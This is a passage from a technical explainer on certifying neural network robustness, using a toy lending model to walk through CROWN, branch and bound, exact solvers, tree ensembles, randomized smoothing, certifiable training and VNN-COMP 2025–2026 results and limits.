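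As Zhong and colleagues describe it, CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it. For a lower bound on the score, the line must lie below the ReLU where the unit adds to the score and above it where the unit subtracts. CROWN then writes each unit's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, and repeats these two steps until the formula is in terms of the network's inputs. The choice of line depends on the range of each unit's input, so CROWN finds those ranges beforehand by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

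In the lending model, $c-v$ is never negative inside the square, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-v)$ is simply $c-v$. The input to the second unit, $z = c+v-1$, runs from $L=-0.2$ to $U=0.2$. This unit subtracts from the score, so CROWN needs a line above the ReLU, and the tightest one joins its two endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{U(z-L)}{U-L} = 0.5z + 0.1$$

Substituting this into the score gives

$$s \ge (c-v) - \big(0.5(c+v-1) + 0.1\big) + 0.15 = 0.5c - 1.5v + 0.55$$

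The final step finds the lowest value of this formula in the square. Since $c$ has a positive coefficient and $v$ a negative one, the lowest value is at $c=0.5$, $v=0.5$:

$$0.25 - 0.75 + 0.55 = 0.05$$

The bound is positive, so the contract lends to everyone in the square. Anyone can check the proof by repeating a few lines of arithmetic. The bound is 0.1 below the true minimum. At $c=v=0.5$ the second unit's input and output are both 0, but the straight line puts the output at 0.1.

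When a ReLU adds to the score and its input can have either sign, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. CROWN picks the slope by a simple rule, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best one. The choice matters at a radius of 0.12, where $c-v$ can fall to −0.04. A slope of 1 on the first unit gives a lower bound of −0.01 on the score, and a slope of 0 gives −0.09, so both proofs fail. A slope of 0.5 makes the $c$ terms cancel, leaving $s \ge 0.53 - v$. Since $v$ is at most 0.52, the score is at least 0.01, which certifies the decision.

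### Splitting into cases

When linear bounds are too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each separately. The verifier stops working on a case once its bound is good enough, and splits the remaining cases again.

At radius 0.1, the straight line for the second unit caused the whole error, so the natural split is on the sign of $c+v-1$. If $c+v-1 \le 0$, the second unit is off and

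$$s = (c-v) + 0.15 \ge 0 + 0.15 = 0.15$$

If $c+v-1 \ge 0$, the second unit passes its input through unchanged and

$$s = (c-v) - (c+v-1) + 0.15 = 1.15 - 2v \ge 1.15 - 1 = 0.15$$

Both cases give 0.15. The model reaches this score at $c=v=0.5$, so it is the true minimum.

A verifier can also split the input ranges, which makes even interval arithmetic sufficient here. For volatility between 0.3 and 0.4, intervals give a lower bound of 0.15. For volatility between 0.4 and 0.5, they still give −0.05, so the verifier also halves the collateral range, and each half gives 0.05. The three resulting pieces cover the square, and all of them pass. Input splitting suits models with only a few inputs, as many scoring models have. With 3,000 pixel values, halving every range once would produce $2^{3000}$ pieces.

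For large networks, verifiers usually split on units. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN, which uses each case's condition (such as $c+v-1 \le 0$) to tighten the bounds, according to the developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. Only units whose input can have either sign need splitting. In the lending model, that is one unit out of two. A smaller radius generally leaves fewer such units, which slows the growth in the number of cases.

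### Exact solvers

An older approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. The user describes each uncertain ReLU with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For the second unit, with input $z$ and output $h$, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le 0.2a, \quad h \le z + 0.2(1-a)$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $h=0$ and $z \le 0$, so the unit is off, while $a=1$ forces $h=z$, so it is on. The solver then minimises $(c-v) - h + 0.15$ over $c$, $v$, $h$ and $a$. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in operations research.

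Solvers usually start by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints gives $2h \le z + 0.2$, or $h \le 0.5z + 0.1$, which is CROWN's straight line. The first answer is therefore 0.05, at a meaningless point where the unit is half on. The solver then tries $a=0$ and $a=1$ separately and gets 0.15 both times. On a network this small, the exact solver does the same work as branch and bound, in a different notation.

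| Method | Lower bound at radius 0.1 | Largest radius it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | 0.0875 |
| CROWN | 0.05 | about 0.117 |
| α-CROWN | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| CROWN with one split, or an exact solver | 0.15 | 0.175 |

The model's true robustness radius is 0.175, so no method can improve on the last row. At any larger radius, a complete verifier returns a counterexample. At 0.18, for example, it could return $c=0.6$, $v=0.58$, where the score is −0.01 and the contract refuses the loan.

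In 2020 exact solvers were still competitive with the best tools. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, reported that its integer-programming tool Venus was among the top performers on several benchmarks in the first VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. By 2025 α,β-CROWN used integer programming only for smaller networks, and it first computed tight bounds with α-CROWN to help the solver. Another strong tool, NeuralSAT, borrows a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the conflict and skips every later combination that contains it.

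### Decision-tree ensembles

Many lenders use decision trees instead of networks because trees tend to do well on tables of financial data. A tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether volatility is above 0.45, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, often hundreds. The rule-based detectors that Chen and colleagues trained to satisfy global properties are closely related to tree ensembles.

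An ensemble's score changes only when an input crosses a threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and cannot guide a search for counterexamples. CROWN's sloping lines do not help either, because the score has no slopes to approximate. However, the ensemble has finitely many possible outputs, so a verifier can in principle check them all.

For a single tree this is easy. The verifier walks down from the top and follows both branches whenever the threshold lies inside the permitted range, which takes at most one visit to each node. Ensembles are harder because the trees share inputs. Suppose a lender has two trees, and volatility can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The first tree gives 0.30 if volatility is at most 0.45, and −0.10 otherwise. The second corrects the first, giving −0.05 if volatility is at most 0.40, and 0.20 otherwise. Taking the worst leaf of each tree gives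 −0.15, so there is no certificate. But this would need a volatility above 0.45 and at most 0.40. The combinations that can really happen are:

| Volatility | First tree | Second tree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| above 0.40, up to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| above 0.45, up to 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The true minimum is 0.10, so the decision is certified. Adding up the worst leaves is fast and sound, but loose for the same reason interval arithmetic is. An exact tool turns each threshold into a yes-or-no variable, adds the rule that a volatility above 0.45 is also above 0.40, and uses a solver to search for any consistent assignment that makes the score negative.

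The difficulty depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of trees. If the permitted range contains 20 thresholds for each of two inputs, they divide it into at most $21^2 = 441$ cells, however many trees the ensemble has. With ten inputs there could be $21^{10}$, or about 17 trillion. A smaller radius reduces the number of cells because fewer thresholds fall inside the range.

Trees also suit smart contracts because running one requires only comparisons and additions. A contract that stores the thresholds and leaf values as integers can therefore compute exactly what the verifier analysed.

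### Randomized smoothing

The methods described so far analyze the model's weights, and they scale poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model, so it works at any size and on any architecture. It certifies a different model, which runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.

The noise on each input is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed model then gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

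$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)$ is about 1.96. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, not the largest change in a single coordinate. More noise gives a larger radius as long as the answers stay consistent, but it also blurs out detail that the model may need.

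Take the same borrower, with $\sigma = 0.1$. The original model approves about 97.1% of the noisy copies and refuses about 2.9%, so

$$R \approx 0.05 \times \big(1.89 - (-1.89)\big) \approx 0.19$$

The corners of the earlier square are about 0.14 from its centre, so this certificate covers the whole square. Its radius also exceeds 0.175, the distance at which the original model starts refusing loans. At $c=0.6$, $v=0.58$, the original model refuses the loan and the smoothed model approves it, so a lender that runs the original gets no guarantee from this certificate.

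Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly for a real model, so the operator uses a sample to estimate a lower limit for it. If 971 of 1,000 noisy copies are approved, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.95, and the radius drops to about 0.165. The certified radius grows slowly with more runs. Even if every copy gets the same result, the radius is $1.50\sigma$ with 100 runs, $2.46\sigma$ with 1,000 and $3.81\sigma$ with 100,000.

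Running a model a thousand times for each decision takes a lot of gas on a blockchain. At the minimum of 8 gas per weight, a network of 10,000 weights uses at least 80,000 gas per run. A thousand runs would use at least 80 million, as much as about 3,800 transfers. Running the model elsewhere doesn't remove the work, because the operator then has to prove all thousand runs for each decision.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand can be wrong on average, or about a hundred in 100,000 decisions. A lender can get more confidence by accepting a smaller radius or using more runs.

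The randomness may be the hardest part. All the validators must get the same result, so the noise has to come from a public seed that everyone can check. But the theorem assumes that nobody chose the input with the noise in mind. A borrower who knows the seed in advance can privately try out applications until one gets a majority by luck. An operator who picks the seed can do the same for a friend. A safer design makes the borrower commit to an application first, then takes the seed from a source that nobody could have predicted at that point. This adds a second step and a delay to every loan. Reusing one fixed set of noise values would avoid the delay, but it would make the model an ordinary deterministic one that borrowers can study, and the theorem would no longer cover it.

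### Training a network to be certifiable

If a network is hard to certify, its owner can train another that is easier to certify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the score at each recorded input. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training adjusts them to improve the worst score that interval arithmetic allows within a chosen radius of each input. For the borrower at 0.6 and 0.4, ordinary training would use the score of 0.35, which needs little correction. IBP training with a radius of 0.1 would use the worst-case score of −0.05 and keep changing the weights until that score rose.

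One such change is to halve the weight on the second unit:

$$s'(c,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-v) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+v-1) + 0.15$$

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, now gives $0 - 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05$, so it certifies the decision. But the new model also raises the highest volatility at which it will lend to a borrower with full collateral, from 0.575 to about 0.767. If borrowers between those two thresholds often default, the change that made the decision certifiable will also lose the lender money.

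Training only on interval bounds can make a network too cautious, because the bounds exaggerate the danger. Training only on attacks, the worst inputs that a search can find, has the opposite fault, since the search may miss worse ones. A recent method called MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two errors:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{intervals}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{attack}}$$

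Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the interval bounds and is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. A low $\alpha$ usually preserves more of the network's accuracy, but the network then needs a stronger verifier than interval arithmetic.

That verifier can be slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to reach a verdict on 2,994 of the 60,000, and those runs alone would take about 35 days one after another. Widening one of the networks raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but also raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

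### Results from VNN-COMP 2025

VNN-COMP gives the best public evidence of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on machines of equal cost. In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones with less support. Each benchmark is a set of questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

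The time limits for each benchmark could total at most six hours, and most questions had a limit of two minutes or less. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points and a timeout earned nothing. A wrong answer lost 150 points, but a tool that guessed would still gain points overall if more than 93.75% of its guesses were right. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

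α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 on the regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 and PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, third with 1,228.4. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox followed. The winner settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular questions, or 95%. That figure flatters the field a little, because 1,080 of the questions came from safeNLP, a benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 weights each.

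The results differ a good deal between types of network:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Weights | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | fully connected | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sorting sentences) | fully connected | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 85% |
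| MalBeWare (detecting malware) | convolutional | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | residual | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| ViT (photographs) | vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | convolutional | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |

A tool can settle a question either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample. Most of the verdicts on the CORA benchmark were counterexamples, which showed that the networks were not robust. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions change only a single pixel. Transformers can be hard to verify despite their small size because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The ViT, CIFAR-100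 and TinyImageNet questions are also harder than average because the people who set them had removed the ones that a basic version of CROWN could prove.

ACAS Xu is the closest of these to what a contract could run. Its networks have five inputs and 300 units, and at 8 gas per weight one run would use about 104,000 gas, roughly as much as five transfers. When researchers first verified these networks, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 questions under a time limit of 116 seconds. A lender can reasonably expect a definite answer for a scoring model of this size and shape.

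### Wrong answers from verifiers

Even a verifier that is sound in theory can have bugs in its code. Tiny rounding differences made some counterexamples work on one machine and fail on another, so Kaulen and colleagues counted wrong results in two ways. When a counterexample had to break the property exactly on the organisers' machine, they found 55 wrong results from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the counts rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong results under either count.

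SobolBox accounts for most of these, and its author describes its proofs as unsound. It estimates the range of outputs by sampling inputs, and reports that the property holds if that range contains no violation. Under the exact rule it still got credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP, although α,β-CROWN, the winner, had decided every property there and found only 433 true. If α,β-CROWN was right, at least 362 of SobolBox's credited proofs were false.

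The other tools' errors are more worrying because users would expect their proofs to hold. In the SoundnessBench benchmark, every property is false by design and the counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the 50 properties, and CORA for 18. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong. NNV includes a statistical mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its errors.

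For 2026 the organisers changed the rules so that a borderline counterexample could no longer count against another tool's proof. The competition grew to 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions, but this time it gave one wrong answer, according to Ladner and colleagues. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and nnenum gave 58. An early version of a new tool, Agate, gave 955, which its author blames partly on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

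Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 regular questions with no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having an AI model write the code.

The 2026 entrants also included a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN, then tries α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail. Without a graphics processor, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Simple methods therefore find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs need stronger methods such as branch and bound.

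Both competitions required evidence when a tool reported a counterexample, but not when it reported that a property holds. If every tool wrongly reports that a property holds, nobody notices unless the right answer was known in advance. Such a verdict is weaker than a certificate that somebody else can check. Some researchers have built verifiers that write out a proof for a separate program to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require one. Until then, a lender that publishes a robustness claim about its model can at least publish the weights and specification too, so that others can test the claim with a different verifier.

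## The limits of robustness certification

A verifier may fail to certify a decision because the computer is too slow, the algorithm is weak, or a mathematical barrier prevents it. Better engineering can help with the first two problems but cannot remove a mathematical barrier. Researchers have proved that several such barriers exist, and each applies either to one family of methods or only to the worst cases.

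### Why exact verification can take exponential time

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time on some inputs. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

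The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". In a simplified version of the construction, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, so the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ gives 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output adds up one such unit for every clause. Because an input could be a fraction between 0 and 1, a second output adds up $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ over all the variables, which is 0 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes both outputs 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given network has such an input could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle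 quickly.

The difficulty comes from the undecided units, whose input can be positive or negative. If there are $n$ of them, there are up to $2^n$ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not mean that any particular network is hard. Several tools settle every question about the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, for example. Having few inputs also helps. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. In general, $n$ units and $d$ inputs give at most

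$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

pieces, which for a fixed $d$ grows as a power of $n$ and not exponentially. Deeper networks can have many more pieces, because the lines bend at each layer.

Some verification tools can handle even networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, as long as the networks are small. Ladner and colleagues report on a benchmark of 100 such networks, made from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100 in 2026, but others did much worse. One of these, nnenum, proved only 3 of the 50 properties that were true.

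How someone writes a network down also affects the difficulty. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. The idea works on the lending model too. For the borrower with collateral 0.6 and volatility 0.4, at radius 0.1, $c - v$ is never negative, so the first unit is always on. Anyone can replace it with

$$0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(c - v - 0.1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1 - c + v)$$

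which equals $c - v$ but uses two undecided units. CROWN's lower bound on the score then falls from 0.05 to −0.05 and the certificate is lost, although the model makes exactly the same decisions. On the competition's ReluSplitter benchmark, the two best tools proved 96 properties in 2026, while SuperSimple, which has no branch and bound, proved 28.

### Bounding one unit at a time

CROWN and similar methods replace each ReLU separately with a simpler, convex shape. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Hadi Salman, Greg Yang and colleagues showed that these methods all belong to one framework, which limits how much robustness any of them can prove. They then computed that limit for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time. The limit was only slightly better than the faster methods' results, and a large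 gap remained between the proved robustness and the robustness estimated from attacks.

The lending model has the same gap on a small scale. α-CROWN's radius of 0.125 is the largest this framework can certify for the borrower, although the true radius is 0.175.

The barrier does not apply to methods that split the problem into cases, which is one reason the leading verifiers use them. Verifiers can also bound several units together. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that link units and rule out impossible combinations. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses curved constraints instead of flat ones, and its test networks include one with about 1.05 million weights.

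Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev showed that convex relaxations remain incomplete even if they treat any fixed number of units and layers jointly and as precisely as possible. They also showed that splitting the input range into suitable pieces restores completeness. The number of pieces needed can still be very large.

### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

Interval arithmetic treats terms that share an input as if they were independent, so its bounds depend on how a network computes a function. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always outputs 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives the range −1 to 1. A network with all its weights set to 0 computes the same function, and its interval bounds are exact. This might suggest that training could always find an equivalent network that interval arithmetic can bound well.

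Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval arithmetic fails to prove.

The impossibility result is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because it concerns specifications that leave no slack, and a lender can usually accept a slightly smaller radius. It also doesn't cover stronger verifiers, such as those that use branch and bound. The same three researchers had earlier shown that every continuous function can be closely approximated by a ReLU network with nearly exact interval bounds. Neither theorem helps with training a suitable network.

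### Smoothing with many inputs

Randomized smoothing certifies a straight-line distance $R$, but many specifications let every input move by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. With $d$ inputs, such a change can cover a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the certificate covers only

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For the lending model's two inputs, this reduces a radius of 0.19 to about 0.13. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, it divides the radius by 55.

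*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that a different choice of noise does not avoid this loss, at least when the noise on each input is independent and identically distributed. Avrim Blum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year for any noise distribution that has to work with every possible base model. The loss affects distances that give more weight to the largest single change than straight-line distance does. It does not affect straight-line distance itself or methods that analyse the model's weights. For a scoring model with five inputs, the loss is only a factor of 2.2.

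Certified robustness is still limited for large images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with a clean accuracy of 72.3%. If the radius is a straight-line distance, as is usual with smoothing, and each image has 150,528 values, the certificate covers a change of about one brightness level out of 255 in every value.

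These are the developers' own results, and some of the certificates must rest on more than the standard smoothing theorem. One set uses noise of 0.25 to certify a radius of 2, eight times the noise. Certifying that radius under the standard theorem would take more than a quadrillion noisy runs per image.

### Certified accuracy on images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The six networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition are a good guide to the state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two brightness levels.

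| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds | Upper limit on true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
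| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones. At 8/255 this total is almost equal to the certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier would hardly raise the certified figure. The networks are fragile on the remaining images. At 2/255 the wide network might be more robust than the standard one or much less robust, and a verifier would have to decide the undecided 14.3% of images to show which.

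Attacks give another upper limit on certified accuracy, because no attack can succeed where a proof holds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) measures this limit as the share of images on which AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, fails.

Networks trained only to resist attacks do far better on this measure. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported one with about 94% clean accuracy and 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That network is much too large for a complete verifier, so the 74% could fall if someone invents a better attack. The best certified figures are far lower. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, as the clear leaders at this radius. SortNet, a 2022 network of this kind, has about 55% clean accuracy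 and about 40% certified accuracy.

Some of the loss comes from robustness itself. Suppose a unit detects a faint edge by subtracting one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's, and the difference is ten levels. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to eight levels can change the difference by up to 16, which is enough to erase the edge. A robust network has to ignore that edge even if it helps to identify the object.

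Requiring a proof lowers accuracy further. To keep interval bounds tight, training shrinks weights and keeps units always on or always off, so the network can draw fewer distinctions. Bartoldson's result suggests that this further loss is large, though part of the difference could be fragility that attacks have not yet exposed.

Two of the 2026 papers use distillation to try to recover some accuracy, with a network trained to resist attacks as the teacher for one that is easier to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports gains about as large as those of the best earlier advances, but its method takes extra time for training or verification.

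### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

The vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, compared with about 86 million in ViT-Base, a standard model. To make the benchmark feasible, its designers reduced the networks to two or three layers and replaced a normalisation step that is hard to bound. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 200 questions allow each colour value to change by only one brightness level, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them in 2026, two fewer than the year before.

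A newer tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This could be a breakthrough, but it needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy questions and the images on which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that declared every property true could get full marks. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks that year.

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, whereas an ordinary ReLU layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x \times x$ lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as unrelated allows any value from −1 to 1. Attention also uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, and these exponentials must be approximated separately.

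At the other extreme, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. When only one pixel can change, most units are always on or always off, so there are few cases to split.

Other benchmarks from 2026 show how weakly size and difficulty are related:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Results of other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | one other settled all 80; the rest proved none |
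| ViT (photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 111 for Vibecheck |
| TLL (networks with a special layered structure) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | several others also settled all 32 |
| NN4Sys (database and video-streaming components) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 | 184 for Vibecheck |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1 pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 16 for Vibecheck |

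The TLL networks are easier to verify because many of their weights are zero. LSNC-ReLU is difficult despite its small size because the property concerns how a whole control system behaves over a region, so a tool has to bound the controller, the drone's movement and a measure of stability together. The number of varying inputs and the property being proved each matter at least as much as the number of weights.

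### From test points to new inputs

A verifier checks one fixed input at a time (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025), so a certified accuracy of 66% means that proofs exist for 66% of the test images. New images are not certified by that figure. The verifier has roughly a two-in-three chance of succeeding on a new image from the same source as the test set, but an attacker can choose an image where it would fail.

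An operator can close this gap by running the verifier on each new input. Suppose a price service may be wrong by up to 0.1 on the model's scale. If the verifier certifies the decision for all prices within 0.1 of the reported one, the true price would have led to the same decision. If the verifier can't certify it, the contract can delay the loan or send it to a person. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the ACAS Xu questions, so this is practical for a small scoring model. The contract's users would still have to trust whoever ran the verifier, unless the verifier produced a proof that the contract could check.

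A global certificate would cover every input in advance, but it cannot simply require local robustness everywhere, because only a model that always gives the same answer would pass. Any continuous model that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary between them, and two applicants just on either side of it get different decisions.

What an owner can prove globally is a limit on how fast the score changes. In the lending model, moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$ never changes the score by more than $2\varepsilon$. This is a Lipschitz bound, and it gives every applicant a certified radius of

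$$\frac{|s(c,v)|}{2}$$

The borrower who scores 0.35 gets a radius of 0.175, which in this case equals the true radius. The owner proves the bound once, and the contract can then work out each radius with a single division.

Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson used such bounds in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) to let a classifier decline to answer when an input is too close to the boundary. A lender that wants a radius of 0.1 could decide automatically only when the score is at least 0.2 or at most −0.2, so that every automatic decision is certified. But it would then refer many applicants to a person, including everyone with $c \le v$ and $c + v \le 1$, because their score is 0.15. That region covers a quarter of all possible inputs.

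On larger networks it is hard to find a bound tight enough to be useful. Multiplying together each layer's bound is quick but usually gives far too large a number, so people either train the network to keep the layer bounds small or build it from layers that satisfy them automatically.

Other global properties require a search over the whole input range, which is possible for small networks with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a network that marks a machine's states as safe is right for every state in a bounded range. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases in 2025, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. The benchmark includes early and fine-tuned versions of the networks, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning made the property true.

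Until 2026, the competition's standard language could not directly express properties that compare two runs of a network, such as monotonicity. The first dedicated benchmark contained 50 queries about such properties in ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples for all 50. The organisers have not yet published a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear how demanding the queries were. Still, the result is consistent with experience with spam detectors, where training had to impose monotonicity explicitly.

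### Certifying language models

Most work on verifying text models has verified a small classifier attached to a larger model. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units sorts the lists into two classes. In one of its datasets, the classes separate sentences in which a user is trying to find out if they are talking to a machine from other sentences. The designers altered each sentence by misspelling it, changing words or rephrasing it, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box, or finds a point where it does not.

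In 2026 the two best tools settled all 1,080 of these questions, proving 418 of the properties true. Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. Someone could write a new paraphrase whose list of numbers falls outside the box, and the proof would not apply to it. A counterexample, meanwhile, may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces.

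In an earlier approach, Robin Jia and colleagues certified text classifiers in 2019 against replacing words with listed alternatives. A sentence of 20 words with five options for each, counting the original, has about 95 trillion versions. Interval arithmetic covers them all by bounding the numbers that represent each word. The guarantee does not cover reordered sentences, added sentences or any word missing from the lists. Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also work on the verifier NeuralSAT, presented *ZonoGPT* in 2026 as a step towards bounding large GPT models, but no competition result yet covers a model of that kind.

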